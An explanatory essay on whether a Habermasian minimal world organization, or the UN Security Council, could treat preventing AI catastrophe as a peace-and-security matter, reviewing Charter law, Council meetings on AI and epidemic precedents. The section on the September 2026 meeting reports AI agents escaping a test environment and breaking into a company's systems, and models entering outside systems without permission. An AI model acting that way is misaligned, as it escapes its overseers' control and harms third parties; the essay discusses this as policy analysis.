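# Whether Preventing AI Catastrophe Falls within a Minimal World Organization's Peace-and-Security Mandate

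## What is a minimal world organization, and what is it for?

A minimal world organization is a global authority with a short, fixed list of tasks, mainly keeping the peace and protecting basic human rights. Its decisions would bind governments, unlike those of a forum for discussion, but it could not tax, legislate on any subject it chose or give itself new tasks, as a world government could. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, and its best-known modern advocate is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The closest existing body is the United Nations Security Council.

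Habermas developed the idea of a minimal world organization with wars, massacres and trade disputes in mind. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case, but some of the harms people fear from it, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events, are as grave as war. If the organization exists to stop the worst things that can happen to people, preventing an AI catastrophe seems an obvious task for it. But peoples disagree about AI for reasons of religion, economics and political culture, and a body that took charge of AI in general would be making choices that the minimal design leaves to them. Whether preventing catastrophe belongs among the organization's tasks depends on why those tasks are so few.

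### Habermas's three levels

In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* (2006), Habermas starts from a dilemma in Kant. Kant held that reason requires an end to war through a common legal order for all states, which he could imagine only as a world republic. But he feared that a world republic would become despotic and flatten the differences between peoples. So he settled for a voluntary league whose members stay sovereign and may leave when they like.

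Habermas thinks Kant missed a third possibility, that world society could have a constitution without a state, because Kant conflated the two. A state is an apparatus for exercising power, while a constitution is a set of basic rules that can limit and direct existing power. Habermas's evidence is the European Union, whose member governments obey European law even though they, not the institutions in Brussels, command the police and the soldiers.

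He builds a three-level system from this, set out most compactly in *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?* (2005). The world organization is the only actor at the top level, which he calls supranational. Its two functions are to secure peace and human rights, and it must perform them everywhere, without selecting among cases. It cannot widen its own remit, and it has no army. States keep their forces but leave the decision to use them to the Security Council, except in urgent self-defence, and lend troops when the Council needs them.

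At the transnational level, one level down, large powers would bargain over energy, the environment, finance and trade. Habermas wants these powers to be big enough to make agreements and carry them out across large territories. In the mid-2000s he saw hardly any apart from the United States, so states elsewhere would have to form regional unions modeled on a stronger EU. These powers would compromise and change coalitions much as they do now, except that none of them could resort to war. He admits that the framework for such bargaining does not yet exist. He leaves more technical matters, such as telecommunications standards or the containment of epidemics, to networks of officials who exchange information and consult.

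States form the bottom level and remain the most powerful actors in the system. This is the only level where citizens have elections and parliaments to control what their rulers do.

It isn't obvious where AI would go in this scheme. In the longer manuscript of *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*, Habermas lists containing "collective risks" among the tasks the world organization should *not* take on, along with reducing extreme inequality and preserving the ecological balance. Read literally, this leaves AI safety to negotiation among the great powers. Yet in the 2006 text he describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, when it monitors the production and spread of weapons of mass destruction, as an executive organ of the Security Council, and nuclear technology is surely a collective risk too. Calling AI a collective risk therefore settles little about where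 it belongs, which depends on why Habermas divides the tasks as he does. One reason he gives in the manuscript is practical, that nobody can solve the middle-level problems by using law and military force against unwilling or incapable states, but his main reason concerns legitimacy.

### Why a short list needs less democracy

Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that others have to obey. A democratic government has this right because the people who live under its laws take part in making them. Democracy requires considerable solidarity, since citizens must accept losing votes and paying for one another's schools and pensions. Habermas argues that such solidarity cannot be extended at will beyond a country's borders. A world organization therefore cannot count on the democratic backing that a national government has, and if it needed that much, it would have no right to act.

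How much agreement a political organization needs depends on what it does. People who share a state must agree, at least tacitly, on a thick set of political values. If people want only to stop invasions and massacres, it is enough that they react to the same acts with the same moral outrage, a basis Habermas calls "slender but robust".

The outrage matters because it supports negative duties, which are duties to refrain from something. These are the duties not to wage wars of aggression and not to commit crimes against humanity. Habermas describes them as "rooted in all cultures". Peoples who live very differently can accept such duties because they don't require a common way of life. A devout society and a secular one can both refrain from invading their neighbours without becoming more alike.

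Because the prohibitions already exist in law, a body that only enforces them applies rules rather than making policy. Its work is more like a court's than a parliament's and leaves less room for discretion, so it needs less authorization from voters. Habermas thinks it would be enough to have fair and consistent procedures, supervision by the International Criminal Court, an attentive world public, and the trust that such legal procedures have earned over time in established democracies.

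The argument depends mostly on the claim of worldwide agreement, for which Habermas gives little evidence. He cites Kosovo, Iraq and the cases of Pinochet, Milosevic and Saddam to show that the world public responds to decisions on war and justice. All of them drew global attention, but that doesn't show that people agreed about them. Kosovo is an awkward example because the Security Council never authorized NATO's intervention there, and Habermas himself saw good reasons to regret the Council's indecision. Governments can agree that ethnic cleansing is wrong and still disagree about bombing a country to stop it. The argument therefore supports common ground on what nobody may do, but the choice of countermeasures needs a separate justification.

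A further difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that outrage responds to something someone has done, while prevention has to begin before there are victims and sometimes where there is no culprit.

Habermas later asked for more democratic backing than a watchful public. In *Discourse Theory and International Law* (2013), an interview by Armin von Bogdandy, he calls the idea of a world parliament "indispensable", though its powers would be limited and shared with the member states. Saramago (2019) reports in *Jürgen Habermas and the democratization of world politics* that Habermas's 2012 restatement still limits the world organization to peace and human rights. Habermas argues that answers to economic, social and ecological questions depend on a view of the good life, whereas everyone has an interest in avoiding violence. Critics dispute that he can separate the two kinds of issue so cleanly.

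### What goes wrong when the list grows

Habermas argues that weak legitimation is enough only if the world organization limits itself to the most elementary tasks of peace and human rights.

Suppose the organization took on climate policy as well. Nearly everyone may agree that a ruined climate would be terrible, but that agreement doesn't determine who should cut emissions, how fast, or who should pay. Because there is no settled prohibition to apply, somebody has to choose, and the people who bear the burden can fairly ask who gave the decision-makers that right. Within a state, elections do. There is no global equivalent, and the strongest governments would tend to fill the gap. Habermas warns that, without equal participation, dominant interests can impose themselves under the guise of impartial law. A Council that had lost the trust of half the world over carbon quotas might well also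 find it harder to act against an invasion.

The list can also grow if people define "security" more broadly. In December 2004 the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had set up to propose reforms, adopted a broad definition. It counted as a threat to international security any event or process that causes large-scale death or reduces life chances and undermines states. Poverty, infectious disease and environmental degradation all qualified. As an example, the panel cited the influenza pandemic of 1919, which it said killed 100 million people in little more than a year.

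Habermas never quite settles what to do about this. In the longer manuscript, he supposes that the world public could come to support the wider concept of security. But he also concedes that the wider concept makes it unthinkable for the UN to keep to its central tasks, and that the UN soon reached its limits when it took on economic development. Anyone who wants AI on the Security Council's agenda faces the same problem, because a definition of security broad enough to cover every harm from AI would also cover most of ordinary politics.

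### The Charter, and the Council as it is

The binding powers in the UN's founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, come close to Habermas's short list. Article 1 lists keeping the peace first among the organization's purposes, through collective measures to prevent and remove threats, but it also includes cooperation on economic, social and cultural problems. The UN as a whole is therefore not minimal, but its power to compel is much narrower than its purposes. Under Article 24, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Article 27 requires nine of the fifteen votes for a decision and lets any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) veto decisions that are not procedural.

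Suppose the Council wanted to order every government to halt a certain kind of AI development. A government could object under Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. But the same provision makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to the peace. To use Chapter VII, the Council must first find under Article 39 that something threatens the peace, that someone has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. The Charter leaves these terms undefined, so practice and case law set their limits. After such a finding, the Council can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or communications. If it considers those inadequate, it can take military action under Article 42. Habermas regards Article 42 as a decisive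 advance, because the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could only recommend coercive measures to its members.

Still, he makes his legitimacy argument for a reformed Council, not the existing one. The reformed Council would represent whole continents as well as the major powers, follow general rules on when it may and when it must take up a case, and set its agenda independently of national interests. It would also have enough money, and enough of a claim on members' resources, to carry out its resolutions.

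The real Council has no rule that obliges it to act, and a permanent member can veto any measure against itself. Article 43, under which member states were to put forces at the Council's disposal, has never worked, so the Council depends on states that volunteer. In Rwanda, for example, the commander of the UN troops warned in January 1994 that mass murder was imminent. The killing began on April 7, and some 800,000 people died in three months while the UN hesitated. Habermas's claim that a limited body needs only weak legitimation presupposes that the body treats like cases alike. Even if preventing AI catastrophe suits the body he describes, the claim that the present Council should do it needs a further argument.

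### The dangers at issue, and a working test

An AI catastrophe is harm that AI causes or makes possible, on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over events. The concern is mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There are three dangers, which differ in how much human hostility they involve.

An AI-aided mass-casualty weapon is one that a state, terrorist group or individual uses AI to design, make or deliver, with the intent to kill. Such a weapon, for instance an engineered pathogen, could cause deaths on a very large scale. The AI reduces the skill, time or number of people that the attack requires.

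A government's use of AI is destabilizing if it makes war with other governments more likely, even if none of them wants war. A military might use AI to speed up nuclear launch decisions so much that its officers have no time to check whether an alarm is false. Or one country might use AI to become so good at finding another's hidden missiles that both sides see an advantage in striking first.

In a loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. This could begin inside one company's data centre, without an attacker or a dispute between countries.

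Four conditions can serve as a working test of whether a danger is a security matter for a minimal world organization. They draw on Habermas and on the Charter, but neither states them:

1. The harm is grave and crosses borders. The Council's responsibility is for *international* peace, and Habermas's cases are wars and mass crimes. (In his scheme, atrocities within one country come before the organization as violations of human rights, whether or not they spill over.)
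2. No state can contain the danger alone. Habermas observes that even a superpower can no longer guarantee its people's security without the help of other nations. Where one government can deal with a problem at home, there is little reason to go over its head.
3. People with differing moral outlooks share a prohibition against it. This is the negative duty of the legitimacy argument. It leaves open whether they must hold to the prohibition out of conviction or may do so only out of prudence, a distinction that the American philosopher John Rawls thought important.
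4. Common measures could help. Article 1 calls for collective measures that are *effective*, and Habermas keeps away from the world organization those problems that pressure on states cannot solve. Everyone may dread a danger and condemn whoever brings it about, and yet inspections, sanctions and force might do nothing to reduce it.

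## What has the Security Council said and done about AI?

The Security Council has discussed AI repeatedly since July 2023, but it has not ordered states or companies to do anything about it. Its one statement on science and technology in general, from October 2024, does not mention AI.

Speakers at these meetings often fail to distinguish three claims: that AI affects international security, that the Council should discuss it, and that the Council should bind states to act. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired a Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), he makes the first two claims and comes close to the third. He writes that AI models had acted outside the limits their designers intended and were therefore a real threat, that France judged the risk serious enough for the Council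 to take up, and that the meeting began an irreversible international effort to regulate AI. But regulation could come from national laws, a treaty or the Council, and the seriousness of the threat doesn't determine which of these to use.

Whether AI affects security is a question of evidence, separate from whether the Council can discuss AI or bind states to act on it. A discussion takes little more than one willing member, since the presidency rotates every month and the country that holds it can organize a meeting on a subject it cares about. Binding states is much harder because any permanent member can veto the decision. A long list of meetings therefore shows that several governments want AI discussed, but gives very little indication of whether the Council could agree on a binding decision.

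Security Council Report, an independent group that monitors the Council, counted 23 meetings on technology between late 2016 and the end of 2025 (*Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that members host outside the Council's official programme. The group attributes this partly to the political sensitivity of cybersecurity and related subjects. Five of the 23 dealt with AI, and three of those were formal. Technology has no agenda item of its own and no regular cycle of reports, so a meeting usually happens because a member wants one.

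### The first meeting, July 2023

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on July 18, 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China compared AI that nobody restrains to a "runaway horse", while the United States objected to governments using AI for censorship or repression.

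These dangers are quite different. A technology that escapes its makers' control threatens everyone, including the government that sponsored it, whereas censorship is aimed at a government's own citizens. Governments that censor are unlikely to agree that censorship is a problem for international security.

Brazil accepted that AI could affect peace. According to Security Council Report, it wanted the Council to stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned governments not to "over-securitise" the subject by concentrating discussion there. To securitize an issue is to present it as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. A government can, without contradiction, fully accept that AI could affect peace and only partly accept that the Council is the right forum for it.

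The Council adopted nothing at this meeting. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal one on AI and disinformation.

### How members weakened the 2024 statement

The Council's one adopted text on AI came out of a briefing on scientific developments that Switzerland organized during its presidency in October 2024. The briefing focused particularly on neurotechnology (devices that interact with the nervous system) rather than AI. Switzerland also proposed the text, a presidential statement, which the Council's president makes on behalf of all fifteen members and only if every one of them agrees. Such a statement records a common position but does not order anyone to do anything.

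Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security”* (2024) describes the drafting. Switzerland circulated its first version on October 4. Members met once in person, then negotiated by email. They used a "silence procedure", under which a draft passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Members objected three times before a revised draft passed on October 21.

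The first draft invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances in the UN's conflict prevention and mission planning, to cover them in his reports on situations on the Council's agenda, and to brief the Council on the subject once a year. One member asked to remove this paragraph, and the others accepted. Early versions also required that the use of scientific advances comply with humanitarian and human rights law, and called for responsible and ethical use. Members removed those passages too, also at one member's request. They also dropped references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists. They added, among other things, an acknowledgement of the General Assembly's work and language on sharing technology with poorer countries.

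The drafters also dropped the word "anticipate". Switzerland (2024) had summed up its appeal with the words "In a word: to anticipate." Earlier drafts referred to both anticipating the impact of scientific developments and taking it into account. In the adopted text, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), members commit only to "take into account scientific advances more systematically". This applies only where appropriate, in line with the Council's mandate, and as far as the advances affect international peace and security.

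The statement keeps some traces of the original idea, but none of them commits the Council to look ahead. It refers to "anticipated developments" and mentions strategic foresight twice, once when it repeats a call from another UN declaration and once when it takes note of plans to improve the UN as a whole.

The change matters for AI because a body can wait until a scientific advance has done damage before taking it into account. Preventing a catastrophe requires acting earlier, and Security Council Report points out that the security implications of a new technology may become visible only after wide deployment, when the risks are harder to contain. A cautious government could still have had a good reason to object, because a standing commitment to anticipate scientific advances would give the Council grounds to look into almost any line of research. A body with a short list of tasks should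 be wary of that.

All fifteen members recognized that scientific breakthroughs could carry risks for international peace. Even Russia agreed, though it has generally resisted Council debates on technology. This thin agreement supports the first claim and, weakly, the second.

### Conflicting advice, December 2024 to December 2025

The United States convened the next formal meeting on AI on December 19, 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who chaired it, spoke of more destructive cyberattacks, AI surveillance that targets journalists and dissidents, and weapons whose malfunctioning algorithms accidentally start a conflict. He wanted "rules of the road" for AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was most alarmed by the integration of AI with nuclear weapons, and asked for new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026.

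The two scientists who advised the Council were less alarmed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed any existential risk. He said existing systems could not really reason or plan, and that the superintelligent ones that might follow in a decade or two would "do our bidding". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University proposed an international AI research institute that would also set norms for responsible development.

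Nine months later, the Council heard nearly the opposite view. On September 24, 2025, South Korea held the first open debate on AI, chaired by its president, Lee Jae Myung. States outside the Council may also speak in open debates. According to the transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that nobody knew how to design AI systems that would always follow instructions. He believed that if capabilities kept growing without such knowledge, AI could end up irreversibly outside anyone's control. He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small.

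LeCun and Bengio agreed that AI would eventually match or surpass human abilities. They disagreed about whether people would stay in charge, and the Council had no means of its own to judge between them. LeCun's description of AI systems as unable to plan was soon out of date. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were carrying out attacks that lasted for days. Those attacks do not by themselves settle the harder question of whether more capable systems will stay under control.

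South Korea had asked participants in the 2025 debate to consider the Council's own role, and Security Council Report collected some of their answers. Slovenia wanted regular briefings from the Secretary-General. Singapore thought the Council could coordinate responses to situations "turbo-charged and catalysed by AI". Morocco suggested that the Council consider a measure like resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. The new measure would cover AI capabilities in the hands of such actors, and it is the only one of these suggestions that would clearly bind states.

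Russia doubted that AI, as an overarching theme, had much to do with the Council's mandate, and preferred larger and more inclusive forums. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes another split, between Council members who wanted central governance and those who would leave AI to national frameworks. The debate again ended without the Council adopting anything.

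On December 31, 2025, Denmark, Greece, France and Slovenia, which were then on the Council or had recently left it, issued a joint statement warning that misuse of AI could worsen existing conflicts and create further threats to peace. According to Security Council Report's summary, they urged Council members and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address" the risks. The Council's fifteen members had been unable to agree on that commitment in October 2024, and a joint statement by four states is not an act of the Council.

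### The meeting on frontier AI, September 2026

The Council took up AI three times in September 2026. On September 2 it held an informal interactive dialogue, a type of meeting outside its formal sessions, on practical ways to use AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, rather than on the dangers of AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests why such uses may be the easier place to begin: the permanent members that develop military AI will resist rules about it, but have less reason to object when the UN uses AI for early warning or mediation.

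A counter-terrorism meeting followed on September 11. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), speakers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about naming particular groups and the wording on new technology.

France then used its presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on September 23, the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models built by Anthropic had also entered outside systems without permission. The Council heard from the chief executives of all three companies, whom Barrot had summoned, and from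 Bengio, by then co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI.

France cited two different dangers as reasons for bringing AI to the Council. One is that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France used this point to argue for the Council's competence. The danger is familiar to the Council, which has dealt for decades with dangerous weapons and the people who seek them.

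But the argument is about people who misuse AI, whereas Barrot says he called the meeting because of incidents in which models did things their makers had not intended. Someone could accept everything France said about biological expertise and still doubt that the Council should deal with an accident inside a company's test, so loss of control needs a separate argument.

#### What the experts proposed

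All four invited speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted quick and accurate classification, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

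Altman and Amodei also agreed that advanced models need international testing standards. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei added that states need ways to check whether others are keeping their commitments. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

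That ban is the proposal closest to Habermas's design, because it forbids one act that almost everybody already condemns. A testing standard, by contrast, requires somebody to decide which risks to measure and how much risk is acceptable, and agreement that mass murder is wrong doesn't answer either question.

Bengio would go further than Altman and Amodei in controlling the companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, he wanted governments to license frontier AI and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. He also rejected the companies' defence that competition forces them to keep going: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

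Delangue worried more about who would hold the technology. He thought the greatest danger was "asymmetry", meaning that attackers might have stronger AI than defenders, and a few companies or countries might have far more of it than anyone else. He proposed greater use of open-source tools, which anyone can inspect and adapt. He also cautioned against stories about AI that rely on fear and science-fiction imagery. His concern is somewhat at odds with strict licensing, which could leave powerful models with the same few companies. But a government cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

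In the accounts of the meeting, none of the four asks the Council for a binding order. Most of their proposals would require national laws or agreements among governments. Altman came closest to saying why companies should not settle such matters alone. In Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he says that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and must go through democratic processes and accountable governments. He is arguing for public authority, but the Council is not democratic, and on Habermas's account it should stay out of decisions that need democratic backing.

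#### How governments answered

Barrot wanted AI development to keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of AI governance. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, also favoured regulation. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports him as saying that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. He said people would get the large benefits of AI only if it was regulated.

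China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight. The Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as responding to France from opposite positions. Fu's call for cooperation was too general to show whether China would accept a limit that the Council imposed on Chinese laboratories.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Less than two years earlier, Blinken had told the Council that the United States was leading international efforts on AI. The Trump administration objected to central authority but did not reject all cooperation, since it had a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents. Because the United States has a veto,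 its objection is enough to prevent a binding resolution for as long as that objection lasts.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control over what AI does. But he said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

Bengio had told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", which is almost exactly the second of the four conditions for a security matter. If he is right, the Russian position has a gap. National controls would be sufficient if every state with advanced AI applied good ones, but a single state with poor controls could endanger the others, and they would have no common authority to turn to. Russia could reply that a common authority dominated by its rivals would also be dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether AI is risky than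 about whom to trust with the power to restrain it.

### Guterres's speech and the missing resolution

A new expert group on technology, peace and security, made up of Council members, met for the first time on November 18, 2026. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March, partly because members could set one up without a resolution or everyone's consent. The Council already has informal groups of this kind on the protection of civilians and on climate. They can brief diplomats and help them prepare, but they do not speak for the Council. If the new group works the same way, it will inform the Council about AI but will not make decisions on its behalf.

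On November 24 the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres described current wars as testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting and called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe". He also warned of AI-driven falsehoods, because parties must agree on what is real before they can agree on peace. He spoke of an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states.

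Guterres wanted governments to agree on common baselines for the most capable AI systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and a framework with independent oversight. He did not ask the Council to write these rules, but looked to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the General Assembly created. He said the Council had a "special duty" to ensure that competition over emerging technologies does not destabilize international peace.

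This division of labour gives the Council a more limited job, whose scope depends on what counts as destabilizing competition. Guterres included the rush for minerals and the energy and water that data centres consume, which he said was already causing tension in communities and between countries. If the Council took on all of that, it would be close to making industrial and environmental policy. Guterres had given members nearly the same instruction about competition in December 2024, so the duty was not a response to the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

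The Center on International Cooperation argues in *Aware but Unwired* that Council debates can affect the law even when they produce no decision. When governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control", they may help to form customary international law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Discussing AI in the Council could therefore contribute to rules that bind states.

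The record so far gives this argument limited support. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that a push by around 100 countries to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons failed in Geneva the week before the November debate. Custom also depends on what states do, and if Guterres is right that algorithms increasingly shape decisions about whom to kill, armed forces are moving away from the principle that diplomats keep repeating.

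As of March 2026, Security Council Report had found only one text the Council adopted on technology as a subject in its own right, the October 2024 statement. Accounts of the September and November meetings mention no later resolution on AI, so the Council appears not to have adopted one by December 2026.

The Council has discussed AI for three years without adopting a resolution on it, which is not unusual. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. During those fourteen years it still imposed arms embargoes in particular conflicts, agreeing on individual cases before it had agreed on a general policy. It could do the same with AI if a particular danger met the Charter's test for a threat to the peace.

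## Can an AI danger be a "threat to the peace" in law?

An AI danger can be a threat to the peace in law if the Security Council finds that it is one. The law is clear that the Council decides, but much less clear about which dangers qualify. Nothing in the Charter excludes dangers from AI, and the Council has already called an epidemic a threat to international peace and security, although an epidemic has no attacker.

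### How the Council makes the finding

Under Article 39 the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and no other body has to confirm its finding. Any UN member can bring a situation to its attention. A finding needs the usual nine votes and no veto. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the Council's practice of counting a voluntary abstention as concurrence, as the lawyer Erin Pobjie (2021) notes in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*. A permanent member that disliked a resolution on AI could therefore let it pass by abstaining.

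The finding itself imposes no obligations. After making it, the Council can only make recommendations, call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire under Article 40, or impose binding measures under Articles 41 and 42. The Council has used Article 41 broadly. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to Council practice, the Council has imposed arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions on groups and individuals as well as states. It has also created war crimes tribunals and a fund to compensate the victims of an invasion.

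In an AI case, the Council might order states to stop selling chips to a developer, or to disconnect a data centre. Article 41 mentions interrupting "radio, and other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that some lawyers take this to cover digital networks. Article 42 fits less easily because it mentions only air, sea and land forces, though some argue that its purpose would also let the Council authorize cyber operations.

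### A Charter without a list of weapons

The usual argument for applying the Charter to AI is that its rules concern effects, whatever technology produces them. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force without naming any weapon. The International Court of Justice (1996), as quoted by Security Council Report, observed in its opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". A government that let an AI system plan and carry out an attack could not defend itself by arguing that the Charter predates AI.

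This argument is good but limited. The Court was discussing rules on the use of force, whereas a threat to the peace under Article 39 need not involve force. Its opinion means that the Charter still covers an attack that uses AI, but whether it covers an AI danger without an attack is a separate question. Neutrality about technology also means that AI is not a threat merely because it is AI.

The Council's past decisions about what counts as a threat are a better guide. The National (2026) points out that the drafters of 1945 had one state's aggression against another in mind, but the Council soon went beyond this. It has acted on civil wars, and in the early 1990s it treated the flight of Kurds from Iraq and the human tragedy in Somalia as threats to international peace and security. In January 1992 its president declared on its behalf that instability from economic, social, humanitarian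 or ecological sources could also threaten peace. But there was fighting in both Iraq and Somalia, so disease is a better test of whether the Council can act on a danger that nobody intends.

### Ebola and COVID-19

At the end of August 2014, the presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea asked the UN for help with an Ebola outbreak. By mid-September, the number of cases was doubling every three weeks. The Security Council responded by unanimously adopting resolution 2177, which determined that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" (United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). The resolution had 130 co-sponsors, more than any before it.

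On July 1, 2020, the Council voted 15 to 0 for resolution 2532 on COVID-19, which by then had killed far more people than the Ebola outbreak. Yet the Council used more cautious wording, considering the pandemic only "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council*, 2020).

The stronger finding did not lead to the stronger measures. In 2014 the Council *encouraged* the three governments to organize diagnosis and isolation, *called on* other states to lift border restrictions, and *urged* them to send medical staff. In 2020 it *demanded* an immediate end to hostilities in every conflict on its agenda. It also called on the warring parties to pause for at least 90 days so that aid could get through, with an exception for operations against the Islamic State, Al Qaeda and other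 terrorist groups it had designated. Neither resolution cited Chapter VII or imposed sanctions.

The 2020 demand was stronger because it was for a ceasefire, a more familiar subject for the Council. The International Crisis Group reports that members settled on a ceasefire partly because it clearly fell within the Council's remit, when some diplomats worried about straying beyond security. Ilja Richard Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, attributes the delay and the weakened text to a quarrel between the United States and China over the virus's name and origin and over the World Health Organization, so the weaker finding also had little to do with how dangerous the virus was. The same two governments had worked together on the Ebola resolution in 2014. If they quarreled over an AI disaster, the Council might likewise describe a worse danger in weaker terms.

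Lawyers also disagree about what the Council found in 2014. Pobjie argues that a "threat to international peace and security" is a wider category than the "threat to the peace" in Article 39, and that the Ebola finding falls only within the wider one. On her reading, the resolution confirmed that epidemics can fall within the Council's general responsibility under Article 24, but gave no basis for sanctions or force. She admits that the Council uses the phrases inconsistently. Its 1992 resolution on Somalia used the longer phrase yet authorized military intervention. The UN's guide to practice also lists "threats to international peace and security" under the heading of Article 39. The choice of phrase therefore seems weak evidence that members did not mean to use their coercive powers. The resolution's mild verbs and the absence of any reference to Chapter VII are better evidence.

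The Ebola resolution establishes that the Council can find a threat without finding an attacker. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, nobody would have to prove that the developer meant harm. But the Council based its finding on more than the death toll, saying that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries and might lead to more civil unrest unless contained. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, the Council treated the armed conflict there as the threat, and the disease as something the conflict made worse. Supporters of a resolution on an escaped AI system would probably have to explain how the system could cause unrest or conflict, as well as how many people it might kill.

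They would have one advantage over the drafters of 2014, who were dealing with a virus that could not be sanctioned. A frontier model has a developer, runs in data centres and is subject to some government's laws, so the Council would have someone to give orders to.

### What limits the Council

The Council's discretion is wide but has legal limits. Under Article 24(2), it must act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. In 1995, the ICTY, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, had to consider what this meant. A defendant, Duško Tadić, had argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court and that the tribunal was therefore unlawful.

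The appeals judges accepted that they were not a constitutional court with a general power to review the Council. But they had to check their own jurisdiction, and to do so they could examine the decision that created the tribunal. They held that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, which courts can define more easily. Even so, the Council's finding must at least stay within the UN's purposes and principles, because the Council was created by a treaty and is not above the law. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the judges found that there had been a threat to the peace and that the tribunal was a lawful measure under Article 41.

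They did not need to say where the limit lies, because Yugoslavia had been at war for years and Tadić had stopped disputing that there was a threat. A peacetime finding that AI is a threat to the peace would test the limit much harder.

The UN's purposes exclude very little, since they extend well beyond keeping the peace, so its principles might limit the Security Council more. For example, if the Council banned frontier AI everywhere except in its five permanent members, other governments could object that Article 2 bases the UN on the sovereign equality of all its members.

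It is unclear which court would hear a challenge to an Article 39 finding. In 1971 the International Court of Justice stated that it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN organs, but it still considered objections to the resolutions before it because its answer depended on them. Courts can therefore examine the Council's decisions when the question before them depends on those decisions, as the judges did in Tadić's case, but there is no regular procedure for appealing such a finding. Pobjie adds that the legal effect would be uncertain if the Council did exceed its powers.

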